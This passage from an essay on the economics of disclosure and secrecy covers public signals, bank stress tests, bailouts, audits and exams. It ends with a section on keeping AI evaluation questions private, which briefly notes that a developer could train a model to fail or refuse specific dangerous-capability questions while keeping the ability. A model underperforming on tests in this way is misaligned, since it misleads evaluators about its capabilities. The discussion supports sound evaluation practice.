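| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

On average, subjects gave the public signal more weight as matching became more important. Morris and Shin predicted this, but the effect was smaller than in equilibrium. Individuals differed widely. At r = 0.75, about 22 per cent of subjects weighted the signals equally, while 12.5 per cent ignored the private signal. Only 3 per cent were close to the equilibrium weight.

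The third column assumes that people reason for only two steps. Someone who takes one step chooses her best estimate of the hidden number. Someone who takes two steps realises that others will use the public signal in their estimates, and adjusts her choice to match theirs. She doesn't realise that they are making the same adjustment, so she moves less towards the public signal than she would if she reasoned further.

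If everyone in Morris and Shin's model reasons for two steps, with r = 0.75 and β = 1, an announcement with a precision of 0.125 reduces the loss from 1 to 0.94 instead of raising it to 1.33. Cornand and Heinemann proved that greater public precision always helps people who reason for two steps. With three steps, the announcement raises the loss slightly, to 1.03.

More precise announcements also helped in calculations based on the actual mixture of strategies in the experiment. But this result depended largely on subjects whose weights fitted no level of reasoning. Without those subjects, more precise announcements again did harm in some cases where r was above 0.75 and private signals were more than 20 times as precise as the public one.

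A more serious limit to this reassurance is that the experiment used equally precise signals, whereas Morris and Shin's warning concerns public signals that are much less precise than private ones. Cornand and Heinemann report that when Baeriswyl and Cornand later tested signals of unequal precision, people gave too much weight to the less precise signal, even when they were only estimating the hidden number. When the public signal was the less precise one, this bias could offset the effect of their limited reasoning, and in one treatment their choices were indistinguishable from the equilibrium.

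People outside a laboratory must also decide what to pay attention to. Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) argue in *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* that, in theory, the wish to match others makes people pay more attention to public announcements and then give those announcements more weight. The effect was weaker in their experiment than in theory.

### Alternatives to silence

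An authority that fears overreaction can release an accurate announcement to only part of the audience, as Cornand and Heinemann proposed in 2008. Those who hear it rely on it less because they know that others have not heard it, and those who don't hear it can't react at all. In the running example, with r = 0.75 and β = 1, the best share of the audience is (1 + α)/2.25:

| Precision of announcement (α) | Best share to tell | Loss if that share hears it | Loss if everyone hears it |
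|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 50% | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1 | 89% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

In every row, telling the best share of people brings a smaller loss than silence, which brings a loss of 1. But the gain is small when the announcement is imprecise, and when it is precise, telling everyone works almost as well as telling the best share. If people reason for only two steps, the best share in the first row rises to 87 per cent, and an announcement at least as precise as private information should go to everyone.

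In *Optimal Public Information Dissemination*, Hüning and Meub (2016) extend the model so that people who aren't told directly act later, after picking up a garbled version of the announcement from the media or from other people's behaviour. Those told first expect this and rely on the announcement more, so the authority should tell considerably fewer people than in the original model. Choosing who hears first is also unfair to everyone else, which may make the policy hard for a public body to defend.

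Baeriswyl and Cornand preferred to tell everyone, but in words that different listeners will interpret differently. Each person misreads the statement in her own way, so nobody can be sure how others understood it. The bank regulator's "low", "medium" and "high" are also vague, but every bank understands them in the same way. In theory, a suitable amount of ambiguity has exactly the same effect on average behaviour and welfare as telling only a suitable share of people.

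Baeriswyl and Cornand (2014) compared a clear signal to everyone with two remedies for overreaction, a clear signal to only some people and a signal with a different error for each person. In the 2012 version of the paper, they reported that both remedies reduced overreaction as much as theory predicted, but in the published version they reported that both reduced it by less than predicted.

Dividing information among several groups can have a similar effect. In *Welfare fragmented information effects*, Trabelsi found that these fragments, together with a private signal, can reduce people's reliance on public signals.

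Publishing more detail may be a better remedy than publishing less. Lindner (2007), in *Does too much Transparency of Central Banks Prevent Agents from Using their Private Information Efficiently?*, compared a central bank that publishes only its overall assessment of the economy with one that also gives detailed reasons. Giving reasons was better, even when people wanted to act alike, because it let them use their own knowledge and rely less on what everyone knows. Suppose a bank announces only that the outlook is poor. An exporter may know more than the bank about exports but nothing about house prices, and she can't tell whether the judgement rests on weak exports or falling house prices. If the bank explains its reasons, she can correct the part she understands.

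The theoretical case for silence is strongest when the authority can act directly on its information. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, added a policy instrument to Morris and Shin's model. The central bank can offset part of a shock, while people respond to the rest using their private signals. If the bank keeps its information secret and gives it the right weight in its policy, the combined response is optimal. In the running example, this reduces the loss to 0.89 at α = 0.125 and 0.50 at α = 1, the same as if people had used the best weights themselves. Publishing the information would only draw people away from their own signals. Cornand and Heinemann found that secrecy is still best when people reason for only two steps.

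This requires that the bank's action be a perfect substitute for private action and that people not learn the bank's information from what it does. A central bank that sets interest rates can't easily meet the second condition, because everyone sees the rate. *How Much Information Should Interest Rate-Setting Central Banks Reveal?* (Gosselin, Lotz and Wyplosz, 2006) extends Morris and Shin's model to a bank whose interest rate already reveals some of its information, and finds that full transparency is then best in many cases.

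## Disclosure that destroys insurance or starts a bank run

Morris and Shin warned about inaccurate announcements. Even a perfectly accurate announcement that nobody overreacts to can do harm if it comes before people have insured one another.

### Two farmers and one lost crop

Two farmers each have a crop worth 100, and both know that a flood will destroy one of the crops, but not which. If they agree now to share whatever survives, each is certain to end up with 50. But if a forecaster reveals which crop will be destroyed before they agree, the farmer whose crop will survive has no reason to share, so he keeps 100 and his neighbour gets nothing.

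The surviving crop is worth 100 with or without the announcement. Suppose each farmer's utility is the square root of what he has, so that a gain matters less to him the richer he is. Pooling gives each farmer 50, for a utility of √50, or about 7.07. The announcement gives each an even chance of ending up with 100 or 0, for an average utility of 5. A certain 25 would also give a utility of 5, so each farmer would pay up to 25 of his 50 to prevent the announcement.

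Economists call this loss the *Hirshleifer effect*. It depends on timing, because farmers who have already signed their contract lose nothing by hearing who will have to pay. Hirshleifer thought it more realistic that people trade before the news arrives. He also recognised that news can be useful. If a warning lets the unlucky farmer rescue at least about 17 of his crop, announcing it is better than staying silent. It would be better still for the farmers to sign first and hear the warning afterwards.

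The effect also requires that people want insurance. A farmer who is more than 71 per cent sure that the flood will hit his neighbour would rather bear his own risk than pool it. If each farmer is that sure the other will be flooded, they won't pool, so the announcement destroys no insurance. Hirshleifer observed that people with opposing opinions may even jointly pay for news, each expecting it to favour him.

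### Which banks should pass a stress test

A *stress test* estimates how a bank would fare in a severe recession. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) examines how much of the results a regulator should publish. In the model, a bank owns an asset of uncertain value and suffers if its cash falls below a threshold, set at 1. For example, it might be unable to repay a debt or have to give up a profitable project. The bank can protect itself by selling the asset to investors for a fixed sum, but only if they pay at least 1. Investors pay what they expect the asset to be worth, so banks with the same grade each get the average value of the group's assets.

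Suppose there are ten banks, some with assets worth 1.2 on average and the others with assets worth 0.5. The table shows how many can sell their assets for at least 1.

| What the regulator publishes | Six strong banks, four weak | Eight strong banks, two weak |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 (average value 0.92) | 10 (average value 1.06) |
| Every bank's value | 6 | 8 |
| A "pass" for all the strong banks and two weak ones | 8 (average of those that pass 1.025) | 10 |

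Silence is best in good times, when the strong banks raise the average enough for investors to accept the weak ones too. In bad times some disclosure is necessary, but full disclosure reveals too much. In the first column, the regulator can pass at most two weak banks, because a third would lower the average to 0.97 and investors would turn down all nine.

Investors break even on average. They overpay by 0.525 for each weak bank's asset and underpay by 0.175 for each strong bank's, and the two totals are equal. The strong banks bear the cost, but in this version of the model no bank knows before the test whether it is strong or weak, so at that point every bank expects to gain from the policy.

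Strong banks may refuse to sell at the average price if they know their own value. Suppose a strong bank that kept its asset would fall below the threshold half the time, and that falling below would cost it 0.2. It will sell for no less than 1.1. With six strong banks, the regulator can now pass only one weak bank. With eight, the regulator can no longer disclose nothing, because the average of 1.06 is too low, and it has to fail one of the two weak banks. Goldstein and Leitner found that, in general, the regulator has to disclose more when banks know their own condition.

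The regulator must also choose which weak banks to pass. The weakest gain most from a pass because they are the most likely to fall short without one, but they also lower the average most. When banks don't know their own value, the regulator should rank them by the probability of falling short divided by the gap between their value and 1. A bank worth 0.9 that would fall short 5 per cent of the time scores 0.5, while one worth 0.5 that would fall short 90 per cent of the time scores 1.8, so the weaker bank should pass first. Such cases require an unusual pattern of risk, however. If the risks follow a normal distribution, the weak banks with values closest to 1 should pass first.

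A policy that favours the weakest could also tempt a middling bank to weaken itself. Goldstein and Leitner therefore considered a regulator that cannot use lotteries and cannot leave a stronger bank worse off than a weaker one. Such a regulator's best policy is an ordered scale, usually with two cut-offs, or in some cases full disclosure.

### Designing the message in advance

Setting a grading rule is a problem in *information design*, which means choosing in advance how messages will depend on the facts. The government that advised a firm on its investment faced the same kind of problem. Goldstein and Leitner's basic model fits the general framework that Kamenica and Gentzkow published in 2011.

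The main constraint is that messages can spread out the audience's estimates but can't change their average. In the example with six strong banks, investors value a bank at 1.025 if it passes and at 0.5 if it fails. Eight pass and two fail, so the average is 0.92, the same as under silence. The regulator gains by choosing where the estimates fall. Under silence, investors value every bank slightly below the threshold of 1, and under full disclosure they value six of them further above it than necessary. If there were thousands of banks in the same proportions, the regulator could pass about 84 per cent of them, and the average value of those that passed would fall to almost exactly 1.

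The regulator must be able to commit to this policy, as the government must with its advice to the firm. Once the tests are over, the regulator would like to pass the last two banks as well, but investors who expect this will value a passing bank at only 0.92 and fund none of them. A regulator that can't make its grades credible would do better to publish every bank's figures, provided outsiders can check them, even though only six banks would then be funded.

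Some arrangements make the promise easier to keep. Goldstein and Leitner noted that if banks insure one another instead of selling to outsiders, a regulator that passes too many weak banks leaves the group without enough money to honour its agreements, and all its members could fail. A regulator might also guarantee the payments. Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2017) pointed out in *Runs versus Lemons* that governments often hire outside consultants to run stress tests, which makes the results harder to alter. They also cited work by Bouvard, Chaigneau and De Motta on a government that knows the condition of the whole banking system and can choose whether to reveal it. Such a government reveals less in bad times, investors expect this, and the outcome is inefficient.

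The same reasoning applies to rescue money. In Goldstein and Leitner's example, a strong bank is worth 1.2, a weak one is worth 0.4, and the government has 0.4 to spend. If the weak bank gets all the money, everyone can see that it is weak and now worth 0.8, so it can't raise 1. If each bank gets 0.2, they are worth 1.4 and 0.6, and investors who can't tell them apart will pay the average, 1, for either. Early in the financial crisis, the US government put capital into nine major institutions together. Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, later told auditors that some of the nine were weaker than others, and that the government had chosen a broad group to avoid stigmatising any one of them and creating panic.

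### Banks that keep secrets

In *Banks as Secret Keepers*, Dang, Gorton and colleagues (2017) argue that secrecy is part of what banks do every day. People use bank deposits as money because a deposit of 100 is worth 100 to anyone, whatever has happened to the bank's loans. If a deposit's value moved with news about those loans, it would work poorly as money.

In a simple example of their model, a saver has 10 and can put 6 of it into a project that will eventually pay 16 or nothing, with equal probability. He will need 6 in cash next year, before the project pays. Another saver, also with 10, will arrive next year and need 6 the year after. If the first saver buys shares in the project, he has 4 left in cash and must sell the shares next year. By then, experts can tell whether the project will succeed. If it won't, the shares are worthless and he is 2 short of the 6 he needs.

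A bank can solve the problem by taking the first saver's 10, investing 6 and keeping 4. When the second saver deposits her 10, the bank has 14 in cash and can pay the first saver the 6 he needs. It promises her 8 if the project fails and 12 if it succeeds, so she gets back 10 on average and always gets at least the 6 she needs. Like the farmers' pool, this works only if she joins before she knows the outcome. If she knew the project would fail, she would keep her 10, and the first saver would be 2 short again.

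She may therefore want to investigate. Knowing the outcome would save her 2 half the time, so it is worth 1 on average. If research costs less than that, the bank has to make it less worthwhile, perhaps by paying the first saver only 5 next year. It could then offer her 9 or 11, which would make the research worth only 0.5 to her. To keep the secret, the bank must therefore provide less money or make fewer loans. Dang and colleagues conclude that banks are best suited to assets that are fairly safe and hard to evaluate, while firms with very risky or transparent projects can raise money more cheaply in capital markets.

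They avoid the commitment problem by assuming that the bank can't interpret the details it hides. A bank that knew its loans were good would want to say so.

Partial disclosure can be worse than either full disclosure or none. *Opacity, liquidity and disclosure requirements* (Stenzel and Wagner, 2021) models an asset whose owner can pay to learn when it will turn out worthless. Suppose the asset pays 1 in a fifth of all possible circumstances and nothing in the rest. If the public knows exactly which fifth, the owner has nothing more to learn. If the public knows only that the fifth lies within a particular quarter, the asset is worth 0.8 to a buyer whenever a circumstance in that quarter occurs. An owner who has learned that the asset won't pay can then sell it to someone who doesn't know. If the public knows nothing about which fifth it is, the asset is never worth more than 0.2 to a buyer,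 so such a sale earns little.

Suppose that half the time the owner urgently needs cash and would sell whatever the asset is worth. Recognising a worthless asset helps her only when she doesn't need cash, so the knowledge is worth half the sale price, or 0.4 in the middle case and 0.1 in the most opaque one. Research costs 0.2, so she investigates only in the middle case. Buyers realise this and lower their offer from 0.8 to 0.67, which hurts owners who sell because they need the cash.

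Stenzel and Wagner found a broadly similar pattern among US companies. The gap between the shares' buying and selling prices tended to be wider where analysts' recommendations disagreed moderately than where they disagreed very little or a great deal. Stenzel and Wagner did not present this as a full test of the model, and disagreement among analysts is only an indirect measure of opacity. The result is still a reason for caution about the "pass" in the earlier example. An investor who checks one of the eight passing banks has a one in four chance of avoiding a loss of 0.525, so the check is worth about 0.13. If it costs less than that, investors will start working out for themselves which banks are weak.

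### Secret loans and the stigma of borrowing

During the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve lent to banks through special facilities without naming the borrowers. It wanted to spare them *stigma*, the damage a bank suffers when others learn that it needed emergency help. Gorton and Ordoñez (2020), in *Fighting Crises with Secrecy*, argue that secrecy also protects banks that did not borrow, because secret loans raise the average quality that people expect of every bank's assets, which prevents runs.

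In the example with six strong banks and four weak ones, suppose the central bank lends to two of the weak ones on terms generous enough to raise their value from 0.5 to 0.9. The average for all ten is now 1, so they all get funding if the names stay secret. If the central bank publishes the names, investors turn down the two borrowers despite the loans and fund the other eight.

According to Gorton and Ordoñez, stigma is useful because it discourages banks from revealing whether they borrowed. The central bank can limit the use of its loans through the *haircut*, the discount it applies when it values a borrower's collateral. In the simple example, banks that had not borrowed could still undermine the secrecy. A bank that could prove it had not borrowed would be worth 1.025 instead of 1, and if every non-borrower proved this, it would be clear which banks had borrowed.

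### Keeping weak banks alive

One objection to all these schemes is that they reward weak banks. Goldstein and Leitner's main model takes each bank's value as given, but in reality that value depends partly on how carefully the bank lends.

Under full disclosure, a strong bank's asset is worth 1.2 to it and a weak bank's 0.5, so the reward for being strong is 0.7. With six strong banks and the "pass" policy, a strong bank gets 1.025. A weak bank has even odds of getting 1.025 or 0.5, which averages 0.76, so the reward falls to 0.26. If becoming strong takes careful lending that costs 0.4, a bank will make the effort only under full disclosure. (Counting the benefit of reaching the threshold would raise both rewards, and the one under full disclosure by more.) With eight strong banks and silence, every bank gets 1.06, so there is no reward for being strong. Silence is also fragile, because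 if one of the eight becomes weak, the average falls to 0.99 and no bank gets funded.

Secrecy can also keep money flowing to banks that ought to close. The model leaves out this harm because in it every bank that reaches the threshold produces a benefit. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) cites research by Gunther and Moore showing that banks sometimes underreport losses, especially in downturns, and that timely examinations help uncover this.

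That is a reason to examine banks, but not necessarily to publish what the examiners find. A supervisor can privately order a weak bank to raise capital or stop taking risks. Goldstein and Leitner suggest that it might be best to announce only what each bank must do, and to require the same of banks that differ in strength. They also cite studies in which publication leads banks to make their accounts look better and makes it harder for regulators to get information from them. The objection to secrecy is strongest when the supervisor is unwilling to act on what it knows, since outsiders then have no way to discipline the bank or the supervisor. Some authorities try to restore caution by leaving banks unsure whether they would be rescued, but this conceals the authority's rescue policy rather than a bank's condition.

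### What happened when supervisors published

In February 2009 the US government announced a stress test of the nineteen largest bank holding companies, which held about two thirds of the country's bank assets. Supervisors normally keep their findings confidential, but this time they published the results and the methods. The severe scenario assumed that the economy would shrink by 3.3 per cent in 2009 and that house prices would fall by another 22 per cent. On 7 May the supervisors reported that ten of the nineteen needed more capital.

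Peristiani and colleagues looked for *abnormal returns*, movements in a bank's share price beyond those predicted by normal market behaviour. They compared nine banks that turned out to need capital with nine that did not, leaving out one company whose shares were not publicly traded. The first announcement and the paper describing the methods had little effect. Shares in the banks that needed capital rose significantly in late February, when Bernanke said that the government would not use the results to justify nationalising banks and the Treasury gave details of the capital it would offer. The cost of insuring those banks' debt against default also fell sharply.

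Shares in the banks that were short of capital rose again when the results came out, probably because investors had feared worse. Among banks with the same expected shortfall, those with larger actual shortfalls had lower returns.

*Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) reports that the share prices of weak and strong banks had diverged well before the government announced the test. Investors had largely worked out which banks were weak, but not how weak. If investors can already tell strong banks from weak ones, withholding the results can't keep the banks in one pool, so publishing them destroys little of the insurance at stake in the Hirshleifer effect.

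*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014), the journal version, also reports the findings about size and expectations. Results from other studies are mixed. The literature survey in *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance* lists three studies that found significant market reactions to US tests and one, by Neretina, Sahin and De Haan, that found no significant effect on the day of release. For Europe, it lists three that found significant reactions and one, by Petrella and Resti, in which bank shares hardly moved.

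A market reaction shows only that investors learned something new from the results, not how much insurance banks lost or how much investment became possible. Goldstein and Leitner add that the 2009 results came with a government promise of capital, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. They think the main purpose of publishing the results was probably to convince investors that the promise was credible.

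### Public money behind the results

Faria-e-Castro and colleagues explain why that promise may have been essential. In their model, silence can freeze lending, because strong banks won't borrow at an interest rate that reflects the risk of weak ones. But disclosure can start a *run*, in which depositors who learn that their bank is weak all withdraw their money. The bank then has to sell its assets at a loss and give up profitable investments.

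Lending can freeze when lenders can't tell strong banks from weak ones. Suppose each bank can make an investment that costs 1 and returns 2.6 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.3. A strong bank can always repay a loan from its other assets, but a weak one can repay only if the investment succeeds. If 60 per cent of banks are strong, lenders must ask for a repayment of 1.25 to break even, and strong banks are willing to borrow. If only 40 per cent are strong, lenders must ask for 1.43, which is more than the investment's average return, so strong banks don't borrow or invest. Identifying the strong banks would let them borrow at 1, but depositors would then also know which banks to leave.

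A government that can guarantee deposits can publish the results and stop any run that follows. The guarantee may cost taxpayers money, and the model assumes that the economic damage from taxes grows with the square of the amount raised. Governments with stronger finances can therefore disclose more.

Governments with strong finances may even spend less than those with weak finances. If disclosure revives lending and no run occurs, the guarantee costs nothing. A government with weak finances may keep quiet for fear of a run, and then have to subsidise credit to prevent a freeze. This result depends on uncertainty about how many banks are weak, and on runs being rare but costly.

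Faria-e-Castro and colleagues use the theory to explain why Europe tested its banks less rigorously than the United States did. European supervisors ran a test in 2009 but did not publish the results. They published the results of the 2010 test, but its scope was limited, particularly for banks' holdings of government debt. In 2014, after the euro area had created financial backstops, the European Central Bank carried out a much more rigorous review, which the researchers thought was probably on a par with the American test. The sequence fits their theory, but other explanations are possible, such as supervisors learning from the earlier, weaker tests.

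## Hidden rules: audits, tests and rescues

Police put the speed limit on road signs, but they don't usually say where the patrols will be. Drivers have to know the limit to obey it. If they also knew where the patrols were, many would obey it only there. An authority may therefore publish its aim and hide how it checks, but hiding everything about the checks is not always best.

### Ten patrols for a hundred stretches of road

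Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used the example of how police deter speeding to work out how much of an exam to announce in advance. Suppose the police have 10 patrols for 100 stretches of road, and a driver who meets one while speeding pays a fine of 100. If speeding on a stretch is worth 10 to her, she slows down when the chance of a fine is at least 10 per cent. If the police announce which stretches they will patrol, drivers slow down only on those 10. If the police choose the stretches at random and keep the choice secret, the chance of a fine is 10 per cent everywhere, and drivers slow down on all 100.

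Now suppose speeding is worth 20 to her, so she slows down only if the chance of a fine is at least 20 per cent. If the police keep the patrol locations secret, she speeds everywhere. The police do better by announcing that all ten patrols will be somewhere on 50 named stretches. The chance of a fine on those stretches is then 20 per cent, so she slows down there and speeds on the rest. If the police named 60 stretches, the chance would fall to 17 per cent and she would speed on all of them.

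The police, like the regulator that grades banks, can spread out people's expectations but can't change the average, which is 10 per cent under either policy. If some drivers slow down at a 10 per cent chance and others only at 20 per cent, secrecy slows the first group everywhere, while naming 50 stretches slows everybody on half the roads. So secrecy is better if the first group makes up more than half of drivers.

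The same reasoning applies to exams, with topics in place of stretches of road and questions in place of patrols. Lazear concluded that the authority should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what will be tested. They will neglect everything else, but they might learn nothing if the exam were unpredictable. Pupils who learn easily will study the whole syllabus if they don't know what will come up.

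The 50 named stretches can change every week. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional, randomly chosen periods of intense surveillance. If the police drew a new list of 50 each week, every stretch would be protected about half the time.

Such announcements have to be credible. Once drivers slow down on the named stretches, patrols there catch nobody, and a police force that wants revenue from fines would rather patrol elsewhere. The example also assumes that drivers don't change their route to avoid the named stretches. Someone planning a terrorist attack might well switch to an unguarded target, and then naming the guarded places would mostly move the attack.

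### What firms do when they hear about audits

In the standard economic model of tax evasion, which Allingham and Sandmo published in 1972, a firm makes the same sort of calculation as the driver does. Suppose a firm can hide 100 of tax, and an audit would cost it the 100 plus a penalty of 50. If it cares only about its average gain, it should evade whenever the chance of an audit is below two thirds. Learning that the chance is 4 per cent rather than 2 should not change its decision.

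In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) tested the model with a tax authority's help by sending letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms, which together paid more than $200 million a year in taxes. Information about audits reduced evasion, but not in the way the model predicts. The firms seemed to react more to the thought of an audit than to its probability.

This is evidence against relying on precise calculations of 10 or 20 per cent. It suggests that a tax authority gains more from reminding firms that audits happen than from publishing or hiding the exact rate. But a letter from the authority may also frighten a firm simply by arriving, and the effect could wear off if such letters became routine.

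There is a separate case for hiding what triggers an audit. If a tax office announced that it audits every firm whose expenses exceed 30 per cent of sales, many firms would claim 29 per cent. They would need to know only the threshold and could do this without any view about probabilities.

### Hiding how much each task counts

Even an authority able to measure everything it cares about can benefit from hiding its rules. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how American law schools responded to the published formula behind the *U.S. News* rankings. Some cut the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to raise the number employed.

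Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test. For the same reason, Bevan and Hood recommended in 2004 that England's National Health Service use more randomness in assessing hospitals. Ederer and colleagues pointed out that this argument is incomplete, because people who dislike risk must be paid to bear the extra uncertainty.

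Their model has two tasks. Say a hospital must shorten waiting times and prevent infections. One takes more effort than the other, and only the hospital knows which. The regulator measures both with some error and pays a fixed sum plus a reward for each score.

Suppose each unit of the harder task takes the hospital 1.25 times as much effort. If the regulator publishes equal rewards, the hospital works only on the easier task. A reward 1.25 times as high for the harder task would make it willing to do both, but the regulator doesn't know which task is harder. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve the problem, because a hospital that finds waiting times easier will pick the contract that pays more for waiting times and then ignore infections. Ederer and colleagues proved that no set of published contracts of this simple kind can get both types of hospital to work on both tasks.

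The regulator can instead announce that it will toss a coin at the end of the year and pay for only one of the scores. A hospital that had worked on a single task would then earn a lot or very little. If it dislikes risk, it can insure itself by working on both. The table applies the paper's formulas to a regulator that gives twice as much weight to whichever task gets less effort. In each case the regulator chooses the size of the reward that suits it best. (The measurement errors are smaller in the first row, so that published contracts work equally well in both.)

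| Hospital's dislike of risk | Effort on the easier task after a coin-toss offer | Regulator's payoff from the coin toss | Regulator's payoff from the best published contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (r = 4) | 62% | 0.060 | 0.054 |
| Weak (r = 1) | 87% | 0.032 | 0.054 |

The coin toss gives the better result in the first row because the hospital spreads its effort widely. In the second row, the hospital mostly accepts the risk that the toss will go against it. Better weights on the two scores would raise 0.032 only to about 0.040.

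In general, opacity is more likely to work better than transparency if the two tasks are nearly equal in difficulty, the agent strongly dislikes risk, the authority badly needs both tasks done, and measurement errors are small or tend to move together. It works worse if the authority knows which task is easier for the agent, if the agent cares too little about risk to work on both tasks, or if the authority's desire for balance is too weak to outweigh the difference in difficulty for the agent.

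These payoffs are the regulator's. In the first row, the best published contracts leave half the hospitals with 0.017 more than they need to accept the job, whereas the coin toss leaves them with nothing extra. Counting that money, published contracts produce 0.062 in total and the coin toss 0.060, so in this case the regulator gains slightly less than the hospitals lose. If risk aversion were much stronger and measurement errors correspondingly smaller, the coin toss would also be better in total, because the regulator's payoff from it would approach 0.070. If the regulator also paid for the score that lost the toss, at a little under 80 per cent of the winning score's rate, its payoff would approach 0.082, the payoff it could get if it knew which task each hospital found harder.

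Commitment matters less here than it did for the government advising a firm on its investment. Ederer and colleagues found the same outcome when the regulator chooses its odds at the same time as the hospital chooses its effort. If the hospital expected the regulator to favour waiting times, it would work harder on them, and the regulator could then save money by paying for infection control instead. The regulator therefore has no reason to depart from even odds.

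A more serious limit is that the model allows only simple contracts, which pay a fixed rate for each score. A published contract could pay for the total and deduct something for any gap between the scores. Ederer and colleagues accept that some such contract could always match the coin toss at lower cost, because it would impose less risk, but they argue that it would be complicated to describe and hard to understand. Opacity is therefore a substitute for a better published rule, and an authority should publish that rule instead if it can make it understandable.

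### Leaving banks unsure of a rescue

*Constructive ambiguity* means leaving it uncertain whether a failing bank would be rescued, and on what terms. *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* starts from the observation that banks that expected rescues held too little capital and relied too much on short-term borrowing.

Suppose a bank's owners can lend safely or gamble. Safe lending earns them 3, but the bank still fails 2 per cent of the time. Gambling earns them 10 half the time, and the bank fails the other half. A failure costs the owners 6 unless the government rescues the bank, in which case they break even. A failure costs the public 20, and a rescue costs it 8.

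| Policy | What the bank does | Public's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always rescue | Gambles | 4.00 |
| Never rescue | Lends safely | 0.40 |
| Rescue one time in four | Lends safely | 0.34 |

The bank's owners prefer safe lending as long as the chance of a rescue is below about 28 per cent. An occasional rescue therefore saves the public some of the cost of failures that are nobody's fault, without encouraging the bank to gamble. Xavier Freixas argued for this kind of uncertainty in an early paper, *Optimal Bail Out Policy, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*. *A dynamic analysis* also finds that a mixed policy can lead a bank to hold more capital and cash than the minimum, unless these are too expensive.

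The benefit in the table comes from the low chance of a rescue, and a public lottery with the same odds would work as well. But a government could hardly draw lots in public to decide whether a bank survives. A vague policy is a more acceptable way to create similar odds, as long as banks believe the government would let some of them fail.

Ambiguity about rescues is least believable for the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage. Once the bank in the example has failed, a rescue costs 8 and letting it collapse costs 20, so the government will rescue it, whatever it hinted beforehand. The owners can work this out, so they gamble. If the bank were small and its collapse cost the public only 5, the government would let it collapse and wouldn't need to be vague. Ambiguity is believable only when the two costs are close or banks can't tell which is higher.

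Nosal and Ordonez (2016), in *Uncertainty as commitment*, offer a partial answer that requires no promise. When a first bank gets into trouble, the government often doesn't know whether the problem is confined to that bank or affects the whole system, so it may wait to see what happens to others. The delay hurts the bank that fails first, so every bank has a reason to take less risk than its rivals, even though they all know the government would eventually step in. In this theory the government really is uncertain, so this isn't strategic ambiguity, and a government that understood the crisis sooner might discipline banks less. The argument seems weakest for a giant bank, since its failure would show that the crisis was systemic.

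Uncertainty about rescues has costs even when banks find it credible. *Ambiguity, Efficiency and Bank Bailouts* (Vinogradov, 2007) shows that bankers and depositors with the same information about a vague policy may form different beliefs about it, and that this difference can lead to an inefficient use of savings. For example, depositors who think a rescue unlikely will demand a high interest rate, while a banker who thinks it likely takes risks with their money. Vinogradov (2010) later argued that uncertainty about how governments would respond to bank failures helps explain why banks did not pass on central-bank money to the rest of the economy during the financial crisis.

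*Bailout Uncertainty in a Microfounded General Equilibrium Model of the Financial System* finds that banks borrow more when they are fairly sure of a rescue, which makes the economy more vulnerable if the policy suddenly becomes uncertain. In the extreme case, credit markets dry up altogether. A government that has seemed willing to rescue banks for years therefore can't safely become ambiguous in the middle of a crisis.

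### Private questions for AI models

People who test AI models have a simpler reason for secrecy. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If published test questions and answers end up in that text, a model may answer from memory.

Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of a certain type of problem, but half the questions in a public test have leaked into its training data and it answers all of those correctly. It also solves 40 per cent of the other half, so it scores 70 per cent overall. It scores only 40 per cent on equally difficult questions that an evaluator has kept private. Dividing the 30-point gap by the 60 points the model would have gained if every question had leaked gives the share that did leak, which is one half.

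This check needs many questions. With 100 in each set, chance alone typically moves the gap by about 7 points. A leak of one question in ten would add only 6 points, so the evaluator could easily miss it.

Keeping the questions in a dangerous-capability evaluation private guards against errors in both directions. If the questions leak, a model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is, and its developer may add unnecessary safeguards. A developer who knows the questions could also train the model to refuse or fail those specific ones while leaving the underlying ability intact.

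Lazear's argument for announcing an exam in detail is that it gets pupils who find learning hard to learn at least something. This applies only weakly to model evaluations, because an evaluator wants to find out what a model can do on problems nobody prepared it for, and announcing the questions defeats that purpose.

Outsiders can't tell whether private test questions are any good. To address this, the evaluator can publish examples, release old questions after replacing them, and let an independent reviewer see the full set. The evaluator also has to control where the test runs, since questions sent to a developer's own computers may not stay private for long.

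### Secret questions and secret standards

A developer can prepare for hidden test questions by making its model safe across the whole subject, because it still knows the requirement being tested. If the standard itself is hidden, such as how capable a model may be before it needs stronger safeguards, the developer has to guess how safe the model must be. The standards in the US government's unpublished framework for testing AI models are hidden in this way.

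Much like secret patrols, a secret limit on a model's risk score can make some developers more careful and cause others to give up. Suppose a model scores 100, each point of reduction costs the developer 1, and the limit is 50. If the limit is public, a developer that would lose 60 by failing spends 50 and passes, as does one that would lose 100. If developers know only that the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 70, they must spend 70 to be sure of passing. The first developer does better to spend nothing and lose 60, while the second spends 70 and ends up well below the real limit.

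The legal objection is that people can't obey a rule they can't know. A secret standard also makes it hard to see whether the authority treats similar cases alike, and hard to appeal a decision, since nobody outside can show that it departed from the rule. Secrecy may also favour large firms, because they can hire former officials who know the standard.

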